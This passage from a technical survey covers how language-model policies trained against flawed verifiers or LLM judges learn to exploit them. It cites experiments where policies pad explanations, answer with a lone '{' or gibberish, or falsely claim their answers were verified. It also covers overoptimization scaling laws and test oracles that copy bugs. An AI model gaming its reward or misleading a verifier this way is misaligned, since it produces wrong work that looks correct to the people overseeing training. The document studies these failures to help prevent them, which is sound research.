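The long-run result of training depends on which type of output the judge accepts most often. Consider two judges on the easier task. The first accepts 90% of correct outputs, 95% of wrong-but-passing ones and 10% of plainly wrong ones, so at the start of training 86% of its verdicts are right. The second accepts 80%, 70% and 30%, and only 71% of its verdicts are right. But training against the first judge eventually drives the share of correct outputs to zero, while training against the second drives it to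 100%, because the second accepts correct outputs most often.

This broadly agrees with the experimental literature. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that initial error rates did not predict how training turned out.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

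A developer can also use a judge without training the policy. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ outputs and the judge picks the best. If the judge only accepts or rejects, this amounts to choosing at random among the outputs that pass. When $n$ is large, at least one output almost always passes. The chosen output's chance of being correct is the probability Bayes' rule gives for a passing output from the untrained policy, and sampling more outputs doesn't raise it.

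In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that when unit tests select the outputs, false positives cap the accuracy of resampling, however much compute is used. On two sets of programming problems with limited tests, they found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its false-positive rate. They conclude that no amount of resampling would let the weaker models match a sufficiently strong one. When they included a penalty for accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

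The table compares the two methods on the three-type example. Each entry is the share of correct outputs.

| Task, and acceptance rate of correct outputs | Untrained | Best-of-n, large n | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 95% | 30% | 72% | 86% |
| Harder, 95% | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| Easier, 90% | 30% | 71% | 0% |
| Harder, 90% | 1% | 6% | 0% |

Training does better than best-of-n in the first two rows because it draws on many verdicts. A plainly wrong output can get past the judge once by luck, but outputs of that type earn little reward overall, so the model stops producing them. In the last two rows, the accumulated verdicts turn a five-point gap into a total loss. The gap barely affects best-of-n because it applies the judge only once.

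The difference is smaller when the judge gives graded scores instead of verdicts. Best-of-n can then over-optimize the score too, because a large enough $n$ will produce outputs whose scores far exceed their quality.

### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization curves

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four ways this can happen, following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant.

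In the regressional variant, the score is quality plus noise, so selecting high scores partly selects favorable noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises half as fast as the score. In the extremal variant, score and quality are correlated among ordinary outputs but not among the unusual ones that heavy optimization reaches. In the causal variant, the score rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Confirmatory checks fit this variant well. Correct date functions merge ranges that overlap by several days, but a policy can learn to merge those without learning the rest of what a correct function does. In the adversarial variant, the policy actively manipulates the measure.

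Gao and colleagues measured the effect for reward models, which are networks trained on people's preferences to score outputs. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As they optimized GPT-3-class policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

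They wrote the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. $\beta$ was lower for larger proxies, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

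Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. They looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might break down for models capable of adversarial strategies, though they thought their own models were not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

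Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies to any way of using the data. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm also makes extra data a slow remedy. If $p$ is ignored, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

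In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, both for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy model, $\log M$ fit about equally well. For the idealized version, Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt with the same kind of exponential as in the three-type example, instead of training a policy.

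All these curves describe learned reward models with graded scores, so their constants won't transfer to a judge that runs tests. But a similar limit on information probably applies when a judge keeps repeating one confirmatory check.

### What the three-type model leaves out

The three-type model is only a sketch. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of errors that a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO-style updates.

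One process the model omits is exploration. It multiplies existing shares, so a type that starts at zero stays there. Rad and colleagues point out that this offers no protection on a prompt where the missing type is the correct one, since training has nothing to reinforce. Real training also works from small samples. In groups of eight, a type with a 1% share appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a 5% share in about 34%. So on the harder task, luck in the early groups could decide whether correct outputs ever gain share.

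GRPO can also favour whichever accepted type is already common. In Rad and colleagues' analysis without a drift penalty, when types have equal acceptance rates, the one with the largest starting share eventually displaces the others. If the same happened with the three types here, the easier task would move from 86% towards 100% correct and the harder one from 17% towards zero.

The model treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit that earns reward on one task can spread to others. This could help if careful reasoning learned on easy tasks makes correct outputs more common on hard ones. It could also hurt if the policy learns to produce a kind of wrong output that passes the checks on one task, then produces it more often on tasks where it had been rare.

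Finally, the model has no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With such a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy gives each type a share proportional to $p_i(0)\,e^{r_i/\lambda}$, where $p_i(0)$ is its starting share. This is the reweighting formula with $1/\lambda$ in place of the step size times the number of updates, so the penalty works like stopping training at a chosen point. Gao and colleagues saw this in their experiments but cautioned that it might depend on their training settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a similar formula for GRPO, in which each round scales the probabilities of all accepted outputs by the same factor relative to the reference model. If the judge accepts correct and wrong-but-passing outputs equally often, their ratio stays where it started.

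A penalty of the right strength could keep performance on the easier task near its 80% peak, even with a judge that slightly favors wrong outputs that pass its checks. But a developer would need some measure of true reward to find that strength, because the judge's scores keep rising after the peak.

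## Training experiments with verifiers that err in the policy's favour

No published experiment seems to have measured which searches or tests a tool-using judge chooses and then trained a policy against that judge. Such an experiment would need a log of every check the judge ran, an analysis of which wrong outputs each check could have exposed, and an exact score for the policy's outputs throughout training.

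The existing experiments have the exact score, or something close to it, but no such log. Researchers trained policies against verifiers that had known flaws or had been deliberately damaged, and tracked what the policies learned. None of these verifiers searched the web, opened files or chose its own tests. The results show how training affects a policy when the verifier accepts certain wrong outputs. Applying them to a judge that accepts wrong outputs because it chose weak checks requires an inference.

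### A task with an exact true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward, which is usually unknown. The policy has to explain the decisions of an access gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls. The gate checks ten features of each request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data includes passwords. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the gate's decision for every one.

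The policy, Qwen3-4B, sees a request, the rules and the gate's decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features' values. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

The true reward depends on two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason gives the highest share. The program combines them as

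$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and subtracts a penalty if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

The researchers then made seven kinds of degraded verifier, each by changing one part of this calculation. For example, the sufficiency verifier tests only whether the cited features settle the decision, and the outcome-only verifier ignores the reasons.

Before training, a developer can audit such a verifier without using a policy. The researchers wrote explanations of known quality, including a faithful one, one that cited half of the real reason and one that cited all ten features. They then measured the verifier's selection error, which is the fraction of pairs with different true rewards in which the verifier scored the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. The error is 0 for an exact verifier and 0.5 for a coin flip. They also recorded whether the verifier's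 scores averaged above the true reward (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic).

They trained the policy for 150 steps against each verifier, with a method that uses GRPO's group-relative advantage. Every run started from a true reward of 0.731. The last column of the table gives the true reward afterwards, on 96 requests to gates that the policy had not seen in training. Paired figures come from runs with different random seeds.

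| Verifier | Average error | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | optimistic | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only: no penalty for irrelevant features | optimistic | 0.19 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only: checks only the stated decision | optimistic | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| Coarse: treats related features as the same | optimistic | 0.04 | 0.844, 0.806 |
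| Noise: misreads 5% of features | pessimistic | 0.08 | 0.821 |
| Noise: misreads 15% of features | pessimistic | 0.19 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise: misreads 30% of features | pessimistic | 0.35 | 0.641 |
| Outdated: one gate rule is missing | pessimistic | 0.07 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge: lists the cited features | pessimistic | 0.09 | 0.865 |

### Padding

In the first run against the sufficiency verifier, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, although the verifier scored the resulting policy at 0.940. Training against the exact verifier raised the true reward to an average of 0.871.

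The policy had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In one explanation from the end of training, the policy cited eight features of a blocked request, including the user's role and two earlier violations, though only three of them had settled the decision. The sufficiency verifier gave this explanation a perfect score. The explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was about 0.55.

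The sufficiency verifier can detect a missing reason but not an irrelevant one, so an explanation that cites every feature scores 1, the same as one that cites exactly the right features. If the policy is unsure which features determined the decision, it is therefore safer to cite more of them.

The sufficiency test therefore resembles a confirmatory check, since both good explanations and the kind of bad explanation the policy tends to write pass it. This comparison is an inference, because Arunkumar and colleagues designed the flaw themselves and did not study how judges choose checks.

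The recall-only verifier has the same blind spot for a different reason, and training against it also produced padding. Its score reached 0.974 as the true reward fell to 0.692. In all of these runs, the padded explanations were about as long as the others, so length did not reveal the problem.

The outcome-only verifier failed in another way. Nearly every explanation states the right decision, so whole groups got the same score and every advantage within them was zero. The policy did not change in 137 of 150 steps.

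The language-model judge did no measurable harm. The policy trained against it reached 0.865, about the same as the control average of 0.871. At the start of training, this judge scored explanations at 0.884 on average when their true reward was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge's selection error was only 0.09. GRPO-style training compares outputs within a group, so a verifier that scores all of them too high by a similar amount does little harm.

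This was a single run, and the judge (a Claude Haiku model) only listed the features each explanation cited. A program then worked out whether those features were relevant. A judge that also had to decide what counts as a good reason would have more chances to make mistakes.

### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the control's true reward minus that of the policy trained against the degraded verifier. Across their 13 runs with degraded verifiers, it was roughly

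$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that changed the policy. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of about 2.3. Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes training by marking down good work.

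The optimistic verifiers did not always produce worse policies. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise verifier had similar selection errors and each did damage of about 0.2, but the sufficiency verifier did so with fewer updates, because every explanation in the group got the same score in a third to nearly half of the steps. Without $u$, lines fitted to the published figures on selection error alone have slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. Most of this reversal comes from the outcome-only run, which had a high selection error but hardly any updates. Without that run, the optimistic slope is about 1.0. The extra harm from optimistic errors is therefore harm per update, and its size depends on which runs are included.

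A developer would also notice the noise problem more easily than the padding problem. The noisy verifiers scored the policies below their true reward, so those runs looked at least as bad as they were, while the runs with padding looked nearly perfect.

### Replications

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second software implementation, varying the model, the amount of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the numerical precision and the random seed. In all ten comparisons, the policy trained against the sufficiency verifier ended below its control, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The recall-only verifier did more damage than the sufficiency verifier (0.122 against 0.083 in matched runs), and the coarse and outdated verifiers again did little damage.

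The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier reduced true reward by 0.218 on average in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the first new run, but the actual damage was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, and ruled them out. Optimistic verifiers again had the steeper slope, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit therefore gives a rough idea of which verifiers are dangerous but can't predict how much true reward a developer will lose.

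Weak policies may be less able to exploit the flaw. With Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, the damage was 0.017 after the standard fine-tuning and 0.087 after a longer round that also raised the control's score. The researchers interpret this as a threshold of competence, but the standard errors are 0.039 and 0.031, so the difference could be chance.

Models trained on the artificial gates were also tested on real access policies from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision among the lowest. Its $F_1$ of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the differences in $F_1$ were within the margin of error. The true reward in the main experiment is also based on $F_1$. The program computes it without error, but $F_1$ can still be a poor measure of a good explanation, and on these policies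 it penalized padding too little to reveal the problem.

### Which flaw the policy exploits first

A verifier usually has several flaws, and an audit of the verifier alone can't tell which of them a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the answer also depends on how often the policy already produces each flawed pattern. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $\hat{p}$ of them contain the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern with false-positive rate FPR, then the expected number of rewarded flawed responses per step is

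$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

In the experiments, a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) answered maths problems, and a language-model judge compared each answer with the reference answer. The judges had no tools. The patterns were crude tricks that can fool such judges, like answering with only an opening brace, writing only "Thought process:", or claiming without any work that the answer is correct.

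In one run, the starting policy falsely claimed in 2.13% of its responses that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.33. A claim that certain theorems proved the answer had a higher acceptance rate, 90%, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the claim about algorithms at step 60.

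Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the untrained model contained one of these patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by replacing some of the correct answers in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each of 14 patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples in a given run, and the researchers rotated these shares across runs so that every pattern appeared at all three. This let them separate how often the policy used a pattern from how often the judge accepted it.

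A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test responses that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two.

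In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would occur naturally. Six further runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin. In four other runs, the researchers used a rule to block one pattern, to imitate a developer fixing a known flaw. The policy exploited another pattern each time, and exposure predicted which one in three of the four runs. When the blocked pattern was one the policy had exploited in an earlier run, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

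Exposure predicts only the start of exploitation. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. This matches the reweighting model in the previous section, in which the type the judge accepts most often eventually dominates.

### Hard prompts and ordinary mistakes

All of the exploitation in these runs occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved in one or two of eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problem set. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse happened in none. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

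The advantage formula helps to explain the difference. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of all responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted response gets a larger advantage when most of its group is rejected, so its advantage was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time is also well above average on hard problems but no better than average on easy ones.

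None of the three control runs, which had no planted patterns, showed exploitation within 300 steps, and in the main runs the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. These results are reassuring about crude tricks, which a normal policy rarely tries, but they are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. If 5% of the policy's date functions had the `<` error and the judge accepted 95% of those, the exposure at 256 responses per step would be about 12, with nothing planted. The threshold of 1.92 probably won't carry over to other tasks, but mistakes clearly don't have to be planted to be common enough for training to reinforce them.

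The judge in these experiments also had a reference answer, which many tool-using judges lack. This should have made it easy to tell that an opening brace didn't match the number in the reference.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a policy find such tricks without any planted examples. They trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths problems. A program first compared each answer with the reference. It seldom accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because they were in an unexpected format. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected.

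With an off-the-shelf model as the second verifier, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned this model to recognize correct answers better, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed set of answers the program had not accepted.

But the policy trained against the improved verifier peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 iterations, the reward from this verifier rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an approximate measure of the truth, diverged from it and later fell steeply. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human graders in a separate test. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier rewarded.

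The off-the-shelf verifier also accepted many nonsense answers in direct tests, yet the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies weren't strong enough to do so. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two verifiers with identical starting policies and explained the difference by the verifiers' false-positive rates. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but also much more likely to accept an answer that almost never appears before training.

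Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify, a verifier that outputs its verdict directly without reasoning in writing first. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They think written reasoning gives a policy more opportunities to mislead the verifier. A tool-using judge can't easily avoid this, because it has to write queries or code and then interpret the results.

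### The dispute over noisy rewards

These results seem to conflict with evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates many verifier errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed, with a fixed probability $p$, every test result for a whole group of attempts at a problem, choosing afresh each time the problem came up.

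Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within one percentage point of this with up to 20% of the groups reversed, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

The advantage formula explains why the policy could still learn. If the verifier reverses all the results in a group, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. The average advantage is therefore

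$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average push has 60% of its normal strength and still points in the right direction. At 50% it disappears.

Egashira and colleagues tested verifier errors that depend on the policy's output. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Under an exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random noise delayed the improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy, which agrees with Plesner and colleagues' results.

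The results were similar when the verifier consistently rejected some correct answers. In an extreme case, it rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, because only correct answers could earn a reward.

Errors in the policy's favour were more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the exact verifier. This case is probably the best match for the date function, where a nearly correct output also passes.

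When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the results were worse, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The researchers think this taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low. A verifier with a lower false-positive rate can therefore do more harm if its errors are all in the same direction.

In another test, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it but still mostly reasoned correctly, and accuracy levelled off. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the word was "python", because the policy started writing code and inventing its output.

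To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was at the start and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases associated with poor answers led to collapse. Phrases associated with good answers tended to produce a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Rare phrases associated with poor answers became rarer and did no harm, much like the low-exposure patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

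### How both findings can hold

Plesner and colleagues tested errors that did not depend on what the policy wrote, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. They state that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

In the three-type example from the previous section, a verifier that gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so training still strongly favours correct outputs. A verifier whose only error is to accept every function with the `<` mistake initially gets only 5% of its verdicts wrong on the easier task, but training against it never removes the flawed functions.

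A judge's errors can depend on the output even when it chooses new tests each time. The errors may seem random, because the judge can pass a function once and fail an identical one later. But if it usually misses the `<` mistake and always notices a crash, the function with the `<` mistake receives more reward over many training steps than the one that crashes, just as it would from a judge that always ran the same tests.

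Noise percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. Arunkumar and colleagues found that 15% noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, while Plesner and colleagues saw little loss at 15%. Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so it got at least one wrong in about 80% of explanations. Its errors also differed between explanations in the same group, which can change their ranking. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts for whole groups of attempts. When they applied 10% noise to individual attempts or tests instead, Qwen3 8B's final scores were about two to three points lower than with whole groups, though they ran only two seeds of each. The training method also matters. In an early version of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, which did not limit the size of each update, the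 true reward fell to 0.083 with 15% noise.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program that runs the unit tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the verifier gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers did not establish exactly what the policy had exploited. Even so, the run with the smaller verifier showed the rising reward and falling quality that Huang and colleagues observed, and here the pattern came from a real model's errors instead of artificial noise.

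### Audits before training and exact checks during it

Selection error and exposure measure different things, and a developer could use both. Selection error shows whether a verifier tends to rank worse outputs above better ones. Measuring it requires outputs of known quality but no policy, so a developer can use it to compare verifiers early on. However, it can give a verifier's error on an output the policy never writes as much weight as an error on one it writes often.

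Exposure takes this into account. Lyu and colleagues estimated it from 4,000 responses for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. They also found that a slightly different score, based on how far a pattern's acceptance rate exceeds the average, better separated patterns that were exploited from those that weren't.

A developer could audit a tool-using judge by collecting the policy's own wrong outputs on tasks with known answers and sorting them by type of mistake. The judge would then examine each output several times, because it may choose different checks each time. This would give a false-positive rate and an exposure for each type of mistake, and the developer could use the judge's logs to find which checks had missed it. No one appears to have published such an audit together with the training run it was meant to predict.

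Either audit can miss a flaw that nobody thought to include. Fuzzing, an automated search for inputs that a verifier handles wrongly, can find more flaws, but training also produces outputs that were too rare to appear in any earlier sample. A developer therefore needs a way to check true reward during the run.

Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier for some training steps and the flawed one for the rest. When the flaw had caused only a plateau, using the exact verifier once every ten steps recovered most of the lost accuracy. The policies usually kept the behaviour that fooled the flawed verifier but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then gave every response the same reward, so the policy learned only from the exact steps. When the flaw had caused a collapse, using the exact verifier once every ten steps only slowed it, and preventing it required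 an exact step every two steps.

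## Tests and inspections of programs and agent work

For most programming tasks, developers have no exact verifier to mix into training, so they may have a judge write its own tests. A test consists of an input and an expected answer. Software engineers call the source of the expected answer a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the test oracle problem. In the date example, the judge chose inputs that couldn't expose the mistake. A judge can also choose an input that could expose a mistake but expect the wrong answer.

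### Expected answers copied from the program

Suppose the judge reads the date function before testing it. It sees `start < merged[-1][1]` and sensibly decides to try two ranges where one starts on the day the other ends. To finish the test, it has to work out what the function should return. The task settles this, since the ranges have a day in common and should merge. But the code suggests a different rule, that ranges which only touch stay separate, and the judge may take this for a deliberate choice:

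```python
# ranges that only touch stay separate
assert merge([(1, 5), (5, 9)]) == [(1, 5), (5, 9)]
```

The flawed function passes this test. A correct function returns a single range from 1 to 9 March and fails it.

The effect on training depends on whether the judge writes new tests for each output. The earlier group of eight attempts had four correct functions, two with the `<` mistake and two that crash. If the judge writes separate tests after reading each function, the correct functions pass tests based on the correct rule and the two with the `<` mistake pass tests based on the wrong rule, so six of the eight pass, as they did with the judge's two weak tests. If the judge instead writes one set of tests from a function with the `<` mistake and runs it on the whole group, only the two functions with that mistake pass. Each gets an advantage of about +1.73, while the correct functions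 get −0.58, the same as the ones that crash.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured test inputs and expected answers separately. They say a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program return something that a correct program would not, and detects the fault if that output also conflicts with the test's expected answer. They ran model-written tests on about 6,000 faulty programs written by five language models. Test suites chosen to cover as much of the code as possible triggered 32–39% of the faults but detected only 1–2%. The inputs were therefore often good enough to expose a fault, but the expected answers rarely marked the faulty output as wrong.

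These faults were hard to detect because the researchers had started with 73,785 faulty programs and discarded the 43,272 that almost any test would expose. When they hid the code and had models write expected answers from the task description, detection improved by about 6.6% on average (presumably percentage points), but most of the faults still went undetected.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models on correct versions of code from 24 Java repositories and on versions with injected faults. The models' expected answers mostly matched what the code did rather than what its developers intended. Older test generators such as EvoSuite have the same limitation by design, since they record the program's current behaviour and assume it is right. The language models did better when tests and variables had meaningful names,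 probably because such names convey some of the developer's intention. They were also better at writing expected answers than at judging ones they were given, which suggests that judges may do worse when they review an agent's own tests than when they write new ones.

### How a bug changes the tests

The clearest measurement of the effect comes from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They used 318 Java methods from open-source projects, each with a buggy version and the developers' fix, covering 233 real bugs. Eleven models wrote tests for these methods. Two models did so both with and without reasoning, making 13 model configurations.

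One of the methods compares two pieces of text. Java can store the same text, such as "abc", in more than one type of object, and the method should treat matching texts as equal whatever their types. The buggy version reports a difference whenever the types differ. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that two matching texts of different types are unequal.

The researchers ran every test on both versions of the code. They called a test misguided if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, and effective if it did the reverse. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.8% of their tests were misguided and 3.0% were effective. When they saw the fixed code, 0.5% were misguided and 8.5% were effective. Seeing the buggy code instead of the fixed code made misguided tests about eight times as common and reduced effective tests by about two thirds.

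Both kinds are rare because most tests never reach the bug. Of the tests that passed on the buggy code, 94% also passed on the fixed code. These confirmatory checks made up about 58% of all the tests that the models wrote from buggy code. A judge that tests this way will miss a bug more often because none of its inputs reach the bug than because the judge copied the wrong answer. Copied answers also spoil some of the tests that do reach the bug.

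Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code (correlation 0.72). Reasoning models had a higher rate of misguided tests than other models (4.6% against 2.9%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better also follow its mistakes more closely.

They also looked for the effect in the models' probabilities. Three open-weight models computed the probability of each token in the finished tests, first with the buggy code in the prompt and then with the fixed code. With DeepSeek-V3, the average log-probability per token of a misguided test was −1.21 after the buggy code and −1.31 after the fixed code, so its tokens were on average about 10% more likely after the buggy code. The tokens of effective tests were more likely after the fixed code.

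### Hiding the code from the test writer

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose hiding the method from the model that writes its tests. A model first reads the method and writes a short description of what it is supposed to do. The test-writing model then sees only this description and some surrounding code. In a stronger version, the model that writes the description first looks for logical errors and missing safeguards in the method. The table gives the average results for both versions and several alternatives.

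| What the test writer had | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Description only, after a search for bugs | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Fixed code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

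Telling the models to look for bugs made almost no difference while they could still see the code, even though a one-line warning had protected judges fairly well against a false note from an expert. The same search helped when a description containing its results replaced the code. With the description, the models exposed the bug in 87 of the 318 methods on average, compared with 45 when they worked from the buggy code.

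A description can still repeat the bug. Two annotators read all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote after searching for bugs. The bug was repeated in 15% of Gemini's descriptions and 21% of Qwen's, while 62% and 47% described the correct behaviour. The rest did neither. Gemini's descriptions of correct behaviour accounted for 80 of its 100 detected bugs.

A tool-using judge has an advantage over the models in this study because it has the task, whereas they had to infer the developer's intention from faulty code. It can write down inputs and expected answers before opening the policy's program, then read the code to find more inputs to test. For the date function, the phrase "have a day in common" is enough to determine the expected answer for 5 March. Vaguer tasks will leave more room for the judge to take missing details from the code.

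Hiding the code also has a drawback. About 16% of the tests written from buggy code failed on both versions because they expected behavior that neither version has, and the figure was 18% with the stronger descriptions. A developer can ignore a false alarm, but in training it can make a correct output lose its reward. If one test in six is wrong in this way and the errors are independent, a judge that runs five tests on a correct program will get at least one false failure about 60% of the time. The judge therefore can't fail every program that fails a test, and needs a way to decide which failures to count.

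### Discarding the tests that fail

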